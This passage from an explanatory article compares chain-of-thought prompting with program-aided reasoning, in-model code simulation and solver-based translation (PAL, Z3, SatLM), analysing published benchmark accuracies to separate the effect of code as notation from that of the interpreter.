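|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ContextHub, deductive** | | | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 59.2 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0 | 73.0 | 55.8 | 64.8 | 84.2 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.0 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 91.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 63.2 | 90.7 | 7.8 |
| **ContextHub, abductive** | | | | | | |
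| Mistral 7B | 21.7 | 23.9 | 46.9 | 38.3 | 59.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.9 | 62.2 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 73.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.2 | 76.9 | 61.7 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 10.3 |
| **FOLIO** | | | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 56.2 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.5 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 70.0 | 16.7 |
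| GPT-4o mini | 64.0 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 25.1 |

Z3 did best on the deductive ContextHub problems, where it beat chain-of-thought for all four models, by 11 to 32 points. On the abductive problems, it beat chain-of-thought for three of the four. It did this even though many of the plans didn't run, mostly because the model had broken the rules of the formal language.

On FOLIO, Z3 did worse than chain-of-thought for every model. FOLIO's premises are harder to formalise, and between 17% and 47% of the plans failed. Failed plans were scored as random guesses, which are right about a third of the time because FOLIO has three possible answers. Excluding those guesses, the plans that ran were correct an estimated 62% of the time for Mistral 7B, 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, 77% for Llama 3.1 70B and 72% for GPT-4o mini. Each figure is higher than the same model's chain-of-thought score, but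 the comparison is not quite fair because the problems a model can translate into valid formulas may also be easier.

The estimate also means that at least a fifth of the plans that ran led to a wrong answer. Z3 follows the rules of logic exactly, so most of those errors presumably came from translating the English into logic. Planning is therefore the main obstacle on FOLIO, and a better solver wouldn't help much.

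Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to symbolic solvers, and that tools beat it in most settings. In these tables, the tool beats chain-of-thought in 12 of 20 comparisons. Their description fits large numbers and the ContextHub problems well, but not GSM8K or FOLIO.

### How PAL and Program of Thoughts work

The tool setting in mathematics used PAL, a method from 2022. Gao and colleagues made PAL's prompts by rewriting the worked examples from earlier chain-of-thought research as programs, so the prompts for both methods usually contained the same questions. Each PAL example had a question and a program but no answer, since the interpreter would compute it. Codex wrote a complete program for each new question, and Python then ran it once.

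The team tested PAL on eight sets of word problems, three symbolic tasks and two algorithmic ones. PAL depends on how well a model can code. On GSM8K, OpenAI's text-davinci-001 scored 8.6% with PAL and 26.5% with chain-of-thought, while its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 65.8% with PAL and 46.9% with chain-of-thought.

Chen and colleagues' Program of Thoughts works in much the same way, but adds a step for answers that need interpreting. In their example, a program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer should be a time of day. The model therefore receives the program's result and finishes the problem with chain-of-thought.

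They also tested questions about company finances, where numbers often run into the millions. On one such dataset, FinQA, Codex scored 25.6% with direct answering, 40.4% with chain-of-thought and 64.5% with programs. They relaxed the scoring for chain-of-thought to allow small rounding errors, so exact calculation may have helped even more than these scores suggest.

### The captured share

One way to compare code with chain-of-thought is to ask how much of the CoT gain a program also achieves. The *captured share* is the gain from code divided by the gain from chain-of-thought:

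captured share = (code − direct) / (CoT − direct)

A share of 0 means code does no better than direct answering, and a share of 1 means it does as well as chain-of-thought. None of these papers reports this ratio, so the values below are calculated from the accuracies Gao and colleagues published for Codex.

| Task | Direct | CoT | Code | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 1.14 |
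| Object Counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 | 1.67 |
| ASDiv | 74.0 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 1.93 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 | 3.10 |
| Repeat Copy | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 | None |

An Object Counting task might be to count the vegetables in a list of household items. ASDiv is a set of short word problems. A Repeat Copy task is to write words in a certain pattern, such as "duck" four times with "quack" halfway through.

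Repeat Copy has no meaningful share because chain-of-thought did worse than direct answering. The formula would give −0.74, even though code did best. The task has only 32 questions, and chain-of-thought got four fewer right than direct answering. Chain-of-thought also did worse than direct answering on two of the other 12 tasks, and the share was above 1 on the remaining ten.

The ratio becomes unstable when the gain from chain-of-thought is small. On ContextHub's abductive problems, Mistral 7B gained 2.2 points from chain-of-thought and 37.5 from Z3, a ratio of 17 that mostly reflects how little chain-of-thought helped. In such cases, the difference in points is more informative.

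The share also depends on whose baseline goes into the formula. Gao and colleagues took most of their direct scores in mathematics from Wei and colleagues but ran chain-of-thought themselves. On ASDiv, they measured 76.9% with chain-of-thought, while Wei and colleagues had measured 80.4% with the same model. Using the higher figure lowers the share from 1.93 to 0.88, so code no longer captures the whole gain. On GSM-Hard, the text and the table in Gao and colleagues' paper differ slightly. Using the text's figures, 20.1% for chain-of-thought and 61.5% for PAL, raises the share from 3.1 to 3.7.

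Results for GPT-4 on GSM8K vary in the same way. Chen and colleagues reported 92.0% with chain-of-thought and 97.2% with programs. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, measured 94.6% with chain-of-thought and 94.0% with programs. When both methods are this accurate, the choice of prompt or model version can determine which one scores higher.

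Applied to Sprague and colleagues' results, the formula gives lower shares for newer models:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.08 | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 1.46 |

For three of these models, code captured slightly less than the full gain on GSM8K. On GSM-Hard, the share was lower for models that did better with chain-of-thought, which would be expected if those models made fewer mistakes in long calculations. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the advantage of code seems to depend on how far the numbers exceed what a model can reliably calculate in writing.

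### What a share above 1 leaves open

Running a program can outscore chain-of-thought on average, capturing more than its whole gain, and still fail on questions that chain-of-thought gets right. Zhao and colleagues measured this with Codex on GSM8K, where chain-of-thought scored 64.4% and PAL 71.5%. At least one of the two methods was right on 81.5% of the questions, so only chain-of-thought solved 10% of them and only PAL solved about 17%.

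These figures limit how much of the gain PAL could have missed. If direct answering would have scored 19.7%, as Wei and colleagues found, then at least 44.7% of all the questions were solved by chain-of-thought but not by direct answering. The questions in this group that PAL missed make up at most 10% of the whole test, so PAL solved at least 78% of the group. The usual formula gives a captured share of 1.16, which is above 1 because PAL's extra successes on other questions more than make up for the ones it missed.

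Some of the disagreement between the two methods is chance. With ChatGPT, two sets of chains written with slightly different amounts of randomness disagreed almost as often as chain-of-thought and PAL did. A perfect choice between the two sets would have added 7.5 points to the better set's score, compared with 8.6 points for a perfect choice between chain-of-thought and PAL.

Zhao and colleagues also read 100 GSM8K questions that only one method had solved, 50 for each method. They found that PAL was better at calculating and breaking problems into parts, while chain-of-thought was better at understanding the wording and reasoning backwards from a result. These differences are plausible, but when two methods disagree partly by chance, a reader can find a reason for a failure that might not happen again. Running each method several times on the same questions would show which failures are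 consistent.

Written steps can still be necessary when code captures a high share of the gain, because a program is itself a series of written steps. In PAL's solution to a typical problem, one line calculates the money spent and the next subtracts it from the starting amount. When Gao and colleagues made Codex put the whole calculation into one expression, such as `5 + 2 + 2`, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 47.8%, although Python still did all the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.6% to 45.8%, when the model wrote only the final equation.

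These short programs, which calculate exactly but have no intermediate steps, captured about 0.6 of the CoT gain. Codex scored 47.8% with them, far above the 19.7% for direct answers, although Gao and colleagues describe the result as no better than direct answering. The rest of PAL's gain depended on writing the solution in stages, which probably helps the model plan. The names of the variables also mattered, as did the interpreter, since Codex scored only 23.2% when it had to state the result of its program itself.

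Adding a calculator to chain-of-thought is another way to correct the arithmetic without changing how the model plans. Wei and colleagues used Python to recalculate each equation in a finished chain and carried the corrected result into later equations. This raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K by only 2.3 points, from 63.1% to 65.4%. Gao and colleagues contrast this with the 6.4 points Codex gained from PAL, although they measure that gain from a different chain-of-thought score, 65.6%.

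A perfect calculator should have matched PAL if PAL's advantage came only from correct arithmetic. This one could correct only equations that the model had written out, and it passed results on by searching for matching text. Chen and colleagues blame this rigid procedure for the small improvement of 2.3 points, so exact arithmetic was probably worth more than that. The rest of PAL's advantage may come from calculations that the calculator missed or from better planning in code, and these experiments can't separate the two.

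## Whether the benefit comes from the notation or from the interpreter

Program-aided reasoning differs from chain-of-thought in that the model writes its steps as code instead of sentences, and Python, not the model, computes the results. Either change could explain PAL's advantage over chain-of-thought. Writing code might help a model plan, since every quantity needs a name and every line has a single meaning, or Python might just be better at arithmetic.

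*In-model simulation* separates the effect of the notation from that of the interpreter. The model writes a program, then works out the output itself instead of running the code. On the bakery problem, it would write the same four lines of Python, then note that `sold` is 132 and `returned` is 6, so `answer` is 200 − 132 + 6 = 74.

| Notation | The model works out the answer | Python works out the answer |
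|---|---|---|
| Words | Chain-of-thought | Impossible |
| Code | In-model simulation | Program-aided reasoning |

Comparing chain-of-thought with simulation shows the effect of the notation, because the model carries out the steps itself in both. Comparing simulation with program-aided reasoning shows the effect of the executor, provided both use the same program. Comparing chain-of-thought with program-aided reasoning mixes the two effects. Python can't run English, so a model has to write code to use the interpreter, even if it does no better with code than with English when it works through the steps itself.

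### Three routes through 40 tasks

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran all three methods on the same problems. Their 40 tasks come from two existing benchmarks and a set of their own. The tasks include arithmetic, sorting, graph algorithms and hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Each problem has one correct answer that a program can check.

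For chain-of-thought, the team told the model not to use code. For simulation, they asked it to write a Python program, trace it in words and give an answer, all in one response. For the third method, they ran the program from that same response, so the model and Python always executed the same code. Six models attempted 1,113 problems with three random seeds, which gives 20,034 three-way comparisons. The table shows accuracy in percent.

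| Model | Chain-of-thought | Simulation | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| All six | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |

Simulation scored 0.15 points higher than chain-of-thought (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61), and Python scored 31.47 points higher than simulation (29.20 to 33.71). The team computed these intervals by resampling whole problems, which keeps all the results for one problem together. McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one method is right and the other wrong, gave p = 0.39 for the difference between simulation and chain-of-thought.

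This narrow interval suggests that any average benefit from code is at most a little over half a point on this mix of tasks and models. Individual models may still differ slightly. GPT-4o mini scored 1.2 points lower with code (p = 0.007), while Codestral, a model specialised for programming, scored 0.8 points higher (p = 0.028). Only the GPT-4o mini result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six models.

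The team also varied the difficulty of some tasks by changing the number of digits, the size of a table to fill in, or the number of constraints. As problems got harder, accuracy fell for both methods in which the model did the execution itself, while Python stayed far more accurate. Grouping the tasks by how fast the work grows with input size shows where Python's advantage came from.

| Group | Tasks | Problems | Chain-of-thought | Simulation | Python |
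|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Binary search | 1 | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Linear time | 4 | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Quadratic time | 16 | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Hard optimisation | 6 | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| All others | 10 | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The overall average gives each problem, rather than each task, equal weight, so the nine tasks in arithmetic and hard optimisation account for about three-quarters of Python's lead over simulation. On the optimisation tasks, Python may have supplied more than reliable execution, because the programs could import PuLP, a library that passes optimisation problems to a ready-made solver. A program that calls a solver doesn't contain the solver's steps, so a model simulating the program can't trace them and must find the best answer some other way.

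Ten tasks scored zero with every method, even when Python ran the program. They include sorting and other textbook algorithms that these models can surely write, so the answer format or the scoring is a more likely cause than bad programs. Without those ten tasks, Python would score about 54% and the other two methods about 19%, so the pattern would be the same.

Low scores are a more serious problem for the comparison of notations. If a model fails nearly every problem in both words and code, the notation has little chance to make a difference. The arithmetic tasks are a better test because the model got almost half of them right, and its scores with the two notations differed by only 1 point. Sprague and colleagues found a similar result on GSM-Hard, where their four models averaged almost the same score with chain-of-thought as when they worked through their own programs in writing. On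 GSM8K, though, the models scored 5.6 points lower when working through a program than with chain-of-thought, so code isn't always as good a notation for the model.

### What the interpreter corrects

The gap between simulation and Python has two parts, because a model can get the wrong answer from a correct program and can reach the right answer despite a wrong one. Let C mean that the program's output is correct when Python runs it. Let *e_C* be the simulation's error rate when C holds, and let *r* be the rate at which the simulation is right when the program's output is wrong or missing.

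Python gives a wrong answer exactly when C is false:

Python error = P(not C)

The simulation can fail in both situations:

simulation error = P(C)·*e_C* + P(not C)·(1 − *r*)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

simulation error − Python error = P(C)·*e_C* − P(not C)·*r*

Tong and colleagues report both terms. The rest of this table follows from them and from the accuracies.

| Share of all attempts (%) | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
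|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 15.76 | 33.08 | 48.84 |
| Program wrong | 1.61 | 49.55 | 51.16 |
| Total | 17.37 | 82.63 | 100 |

The difference is 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 points, which has to match the measured gap because the identity only counts the cases where the two methods disagree. The experiment measures the sizes of the terms. Dividing 33.08 by 48.84 gives an *e_C* of 68%, so the models got the wrong answer from about two-thirds of their own correct programs. Dividing 1.61 by 51.16 gives an *r* of 3%, so they rarely got the right answer when their program was incorrect.

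Even 3% probably overstates how often a model noticed a fault in its code and corrected for it, because, as Tong and colleagues point out, the model may have ignored the program and answered from the question. Some programs also failed without a reasoning error. Of the failures the team classified, 70% were wrong answers, 12% runtime errors, 9% syntax errors and 9% timeouts.

The identity also implies that simulation would beat an interpreter if the model traced programs accurately but often wrote ones that wouldn't run. On FOLIO, for example, many of the plans for Z3 didn't run, and all four models scored higher when they worked through their plans in writing.

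### Translating code back into prose

A model could score equally well with words and code even if the two kinds of text contained different information. Tong and colleagues tested for such a difference more directly by having a model translate programs into prose. They then compared a model's answers when it was given each question alone, with an original chain-of-thought, and with the translated program. If code left out something useful, the translation should help less than the original chain-of-thought.

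Both the original reasoning and its translation raised accuracy above the question alone, and the team found no significant difference between them. But the more detailed results for Claude Haiku 4.5 seem to favor the original. In the main test, where the translator saw ten worked examples, Haiku scored 39.0% with the question alone, 56.5% with the original reasoning and 52.0% with the translation. In a smaller test without worked examples, the translation scored 42.4%, compared with 55.7% for the original. With five examples, it scored 50.0%. The translation scored lower than the original in all seven versions the team tried.

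Code could show those shortfalls without being a poorer plan, because an original chain-of-thought usually includes results the model has already worked out, perhaps even the final answer, while an unexecuted program contains only the steps. The test therefore mixes planning with execution again. It also seems to have used easier questions or different scoring, because Haiku scored 39.0% with no reasoning attached, well above its 23.3% with chain-of-thought in the main experiment.

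The team's theoretical argument has a similar weakness. It treats each text as a core that determines the answer, plus surface variation such as variable names or phrasing. Prose is assumed to have all the surface variation of code and some more. For any linear predictor, the expected squared error is then

error from the core + *v*ᵀΣ*v*

where Σ is the covariance of the surface variation and *v* is the weight the predictor puts on it. The second term is never smaller for prose, so code can't do worse. But the assumption already rules out the possibility that prose contains something useful that code lacks. If a phrase like "work backwards from the target" helps a model choose its next step, the theorem doesn't apply.

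### PAL without its interpreter

An older result seems to show that models are very bad at simulating code. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K when it had to simulate PAL's interpreter, compared with 72.0% with the real interpreter and 65.6% with chain-of-thought. Gao and colleagues concluded that models can specify a plan but can't execute it.

Appendix B of their paper shows why the score was so low. In one example from the prompt, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. A Python function adds these up and returns the result, and the next line is `ans = 9`. No steps in between show the value of any variable, so Codex learned to state the answer straight after the code.

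PAL's test therefore removed the written intermediate results along with the interpreter, so it tested direct answering from a written plan. Sprague and colleagues found almost the same thing in their equivalent condition, but their models did far better when they could work through the plan in writing. PAL's 23.2% shows that Codex couldn't reliably execute a program without writing out intermediate results, but leaves open how well it could have traced one step by step.

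Another of PAL's tests gives better evidence about notation, because Python ran every program. When Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with single letters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain-of-thought in the same comparison. Adding comments that explained each line brought it back to 69.0%. Python ignores both comments and the meaning of names, so the words must have helped the model write the right program, which means some of the benefit of code as a notation comes from the ordinary language in it.

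A later experiment also made the model guess the output. *Chain of Methodologies* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prompting method in which a model chooses a strategy for each step, such as analysing the problem, writing code or checking a result. The method was tested with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024.

| Condition | Accuracy on AIME (%) |
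|---|---|
| Full method, with Python | 25.4 |
| No coding step | 23.3 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 20.2 |
| Coding step, but no interpreter | 14.1 |

Writing code without an interpreter gave much worse results than writing no code. The prompt asked for a program and a guess at its output, and Python normally replaced the guess with the real result. Without Python, the guess stayed in the record, and later steps could build on it. As with PAL, this is evidence against guessing a program's output, not against working through the program step by step. Accuracy also fell on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, but there the interpreter ran the searches, so removing it took away information as well as calculation.

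*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model answers more accurately when it writes out the intermediate values of its code. On BIG-Bench Hard, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 55% when it answered directly, 57% when it wrote code and then only the final answer, and 63% when it also wrote how each line changed the variables. That was still below the 72% for chain-of-thought. When the prompt's worked examples came from other tasks, writing the values didn't help.

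The 9-point deficit conflicts with the equal scores that Tong and colleagues found. The choice of tasks may explain the conflict. BIG-Bench Hard includes film recommendations and jokes, which are awkward to express as programs. Running the code in Python alone scored only 48%, less than direct answering. Together, the experiments suggest that code is about as good as prose for a model on algorithmic tasks and can be worse on others.

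### How accurately models trace programs

How much an interpreter adds depends on *e_C*, the rate at which a model gets the wrong answer from a correct program. Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) measured something very close to this in *ReMind*. They had five models write programs for the short exercises in HumanEval and the harder competition problems in LiveCodeBench, and kept only the problems for which every model's program passed all the tests. Each model then predicted the output of its own program, using chain-of-thought but no interpreter.

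| Model | HumanEval (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1 | 57.3 |
| o1, low effort | 96.1 | 61.6 |
| o1, high effort | 97.4 | 64.0 |

The scoring understates how well the models predicted individual outputs. A program counted as correct only if the model predicted its output for every test, and LiveCodeBench problems had about 15 tests on average. If o1 made only one mistake on each program it failed, it got about 97% of the individual predictions right. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that misunderstands a program may fail many of its tests.

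The errors are often small slips in following the code. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had written a correct function to count the numbers above 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. The function checks that a number is above 10, then drops any minus sign to read the digits. While tracing the function, the model dropped the sign before the check, so it treated −33 as 33 and counted it.

Models also traced their own code better than other models' code. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-V3's tracing accuracy was 85.5% on its own programs but 48.7% on programs by o1 at low effort, although all the programs were correct. In-model simulation therefore tests a model under favourable conditions, because the model always traces code it has just written.

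Newer models are much better at simulating code, but they still depend on written reasoning. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each program had one input that led to a short run and one that led to a longer run. In one program, a loop repeated five times in the short run and 1,002 times in the longer one. The table shows the percentage of correct final outputs for the three models tested both at high reasoning effort and with reasoning off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's minimal setting.

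| Model | Short run, high | Short run, off | Long run, high | Long run, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 46.2 | 77.0 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 19.2 | 71.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0 | 12.2 | 44.2 | 13.0 |

These results help explain why notation made so little difference to Tong and colleagues' models. In a simulation, the plan is in code, but the model still carries it out by writing a chain of thought, so both routes rely on the same kind of written work.

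Long runs were harder even for the strongest model. Across all seven model settings, switching from the short input to the long one turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones, out of 2,397 comparisons on Python programs. Longer inputs can also involve larger numbers and different branches of the code, so length may not be the only cause. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model followed every step, because a loop of 1,002 repetitions may have a simple formula for its result, or the model may recognise the algorithm. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, at 65.5%, when it had to give the values of several variables partway through the long run, where such shortcuts may help less.

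Training can reduce these errors. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded the execution of programs line by line and had a model explain the records in plain language. After training on these explanations, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy at predicting the output of short functions rose from 48.5% to 75.5%. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a larger Meta model, CWM, both to solve competition problems and to predict outputs. Its accuracy at predicting the output of its own solutions rose from 57.7% to 80.2% on one set of problems and from 68.6% to 86.5% on another.

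The trained model could use its predictions to find and fix errors in its programs. On the first set, it solved 63.2% of the problems this way, compared with 65.3% when it received the real outputs. A version trained only to solve problems, with no feedback, solved 60.8%. Simulated feedback therefore gave about half the benefit of real feedback. Maimon and colleagues identify demanding calculations, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms, as the main remaining weakness.

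### Stronger models and other limits

An interpreter should add less as models get better at tracing code. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger models on a subset of 350 problems. The percentages below are as they report them, with the numbers of correct answers and of answers they counted.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Simulation | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 (149 of 350) | 41.4 (145 of 350) | 54.0 (175 of 324) |
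| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 (174 of 330) | 73.4 (116 of 158) | 77.5 (107 of 138) |

For GPT-5.4, the pattern is the same as in the main experiment, but Python's lead over simulation is much smaller. It is 12.6 points as reported, or 8.6 points if the 26 missing Python results count as wrong.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 can't establish the gain of more than 20 points that they appear to show from code as a notation, because the team counted only 158 of its 350 simulation answers. If the missing answers count as wrong, Opus scores 49.7% with chain-of-thought, 33.1% with simulation and 30.6% with Python, which reverses the order. That scoring may be too harsh, since some of the missing answers may have been correct but in an unreadable format. Leaving them out is no safer, because the problems that produced readable answers may have been the easier ones.

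The same problem affects Grok Code Fast 1, one of three models specialised for programming that the team tested separately. It scored 47.7% with both chain-of-thought and simulation, and its reported 56.0% with Python falls to 45.4% if missing results count as wrong. Qwen3-Coder scored much higher with Python however missing results are counted, with at least 48.0% compared with 26.9% for simulation.

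The required format may have affected the main experiment too. The models had to put their reasoning, any program and the answer into a JSON response. A model that would normally reason at length might write less in this format, which would lower the scores for chain-of-thought and simulation but not the score from running a given program in Python. Python's large advantage may therefore overstate how much an interpreter would help a model that can write as much as it needs.

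The experiment also didn't test direct answering on the same problems, so it can't show what share of a CoT gain the programs captured. Because the team chose tasks whose answers a program can compute, its finding that code and prose work equally well applies only to such tasks.

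## What a program leaves to language

Python can add up a list of vegetables, but it can't decide which things are vegetables. One of PAL's worked examples shows how the work divides. The question mixes potatoes, onions and other vegetables with tables, fridges and a chair, and asks how many vegetables there are. In outline, the solution is this program:

```python
# leave out the furniture and the fridges
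vegetables = {'potato': 2, 'cauliflower': 1,
              'lettuce head': 1, 'cabbage': 1, 'onion': 2}
total = sum(vegetables.values())
```

Python adds five small numbers and gets 7. Whoever writes the program has already read the question, left out six objects and counted the rest under the right headings. If the chair had been in the list, Python would have returned 8 without any sign of a mistake. The comment at the top matters too. It is a very short chain of thought inside the code, where the writer decides in words what to leave out before listing anything.

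*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built around code, describes the same division, in which the model proposes a procedure and other software executes it. The model still has to understand the question, pick out the relevant facts, make judgements like the one about vegetables, and choose a method.

### Words that Python ignores

Ordinary words help with this remaining work, as Gao and colleagues found when they changed PAL's variable names. One problem in the prompt is about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The usual program includes the line `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost`. Replacing the meaningful names with single letters throughout the prompt, as in `d = b * c`, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 12.8 points. Adding a comment above each line, such as "total price of bagels", while keeping the letters recovered 10 of those points.

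All three versions of the program have the same steps in the same order, so the test separates the effect of the words from the effect of working in stages. A likely explanation is that a name keeps a quantity's meaning next to where the model uses it. To write `e = a - d` correctly, the model has to work out again what `a` and `d` stand for.

Codex was trained on human-written code, which mostly uses meaningful names, so single-letter names may also have been unfamiliar. That can't be the main reason for the loss, because adding comments recovered most of it while the single-letter names stayed. The remaining 2.8-point loss could easily be chance on 1,319 questions. Gao and colleagues also found that comments brought no further benefit in mathematics when the names were already meaningful, so the model seems to need the meaning in only the names or the comments.

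Without either, exact arithmetic in Python did worse than chain-of-thought with the model's own arithmetic. The 4-point gap is too small to be strong evidence, but Gao and colleagues found the same ranking on questions about coloured objects and dates. The words are only short labels, so this result doesn't show that a program needs whole sentences of reasoning. A stronger model than Codex might also keep track of unlabelled quantities more easily.

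### Errors in translation

Some tools do more of the work than Python does. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into stating the problem formally and working out the steps that solve it. Suppose two numbers add up to 3 and differ by 1. To solve this in Python, the model would usually rearrange the equations itself, for instance into x = (3 + 1) / 2. In SatLM, the model only writes x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the theorem prover Z3 finds the values.

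The table shows Codex's accuracy in percent. "Equation problems" are GSM8K questions that people solved with systems of equations, and the last column is 100 minus SatLM's accuracy.

| Dataset | Chain-of-thought | Python program | SatLM | SatLM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 28.2 |
| Equation problems | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 | 30.6 |
| ProofWriter | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
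| BoardgameQA | 60.7 | Not tested | 79.4 | 20.6 |
| LSAT puzzles | 23.5 | Not tested | 35.0 | 65.0 |

SatLM beat Python programs by 26 points on the equation problems, so a large part of their errors there came from choosing the wrong steps. The two methods did equally well on GSM8K as a whole, probably because most of its questions already present the facts in an order that suggests the steps.

The last column is a rough estimate of how often translation failed, because a correct translation leads to the correct answer unless the solver runs out of time. The estimate is too low where a wrong translation happened to give the right option. With the same model and solver, translation failed on almost none of the ProofWriter problems, which state facts and rules in simple sentences, but on about two-thirds of the LSAT puzzles.

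A solver such as Z3 can catch some of these failures. If the model writes x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, Z3 reports that no numbers satisfy both equations. If it writes only x = y + 1 and x > 0, Z3 can report that more than one solution exists. In either case, SatLM can return no answer. But if Ann has twice as many stamps as Ben in the question and the model writes that Ben has twice as many as Ann, the formulas are consistent, so Z3 solves the wrong problem.

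In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) call accurate translation the main obstacle to this kind of reasoning. Their system sends the solver's error messages back to the model so it can repair formulas that won't run, but a misread sentence produces no error message. They also point out that translating logic problems often takes more knowledge of the world than translating mathematical ones. Suppose a premise says that a conductor from Prague published a book in 1946, and the question is whether a Czech person wrote a book that year. The solver can't prove this unless the translation adds that people from Prague are Czech and that this conductor wrote the book she published. The text states neither, and she might not have written it.

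Both teams kept English next to the formulas, as PAL did with its variable names. Ye and colleagues found that comments made the translations more accurate, and Pan and colleagues paired each formula in their prompts with the sentence it came from. *LINC* (2023), which also combines a language model with a logic prover, reports that its mistakes differ greatly from those of chain-of-thought in type and frequency. Translating a problem therefore removes some errors from the reasoning but introduces new ones.

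### A graph described in prose

Stronger models still make translation errors. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on seven tasks with data structures, which are standard ways of organising data, such as queues and graphs. Besides the ordinary prompt, they used three code modes. In the first, the model could write code but had to work out the result itself. In the second, it had to do both. In the third, it wrote only a program, and Python ran it. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

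| Model | Ordinary prompt | Code optional, not run | Code required, not run | Code run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 38 | 38 | 95 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 43 | 42 | 74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 | 57 | 55 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 41 | 41 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 55 | 53 | 57 |

Code made almost no difference unless Python ran it, as Tong and colleagues found. The small gains for the Gemini models are misleading, because they often gave an answer instead of the program the prompt asked for. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote code for only 1% of the array problems, though it got those right.

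One of the seven tasks describes a graph through a story about planets connected by space tunnels. The model has to list the planets in the order a ship visits them under a fixed search rule. Each sentence describes a tunnel in a different way, and some mention planets that the tunnel doesn't reach. In another task, the model builds a graph from points in space, a standard problem in computer graphics.

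| Model | Points, ordinary prompt | Points, code run | Story, ordinary prompt | Story, code run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 93 | 1 | 86 |
| o4-mini | 83 | 99 | 43 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 98 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 96 | 1 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 68 | 0 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 64 | 12 | 24 |

Running code raised every model's score on the story, and GPT-4.1's rose from 1% to 86%, so He and colleagues go too far in concluding that code helps with standard tasks and fails on ones in natural language. But both Claude models, which were nearly perfect on the points, failed on most of the stories. He and colleagues found that models turned a plain sentence about a tunnel into a line of code but missed other phrasings, such as one about couriers who often travel the tunnel.

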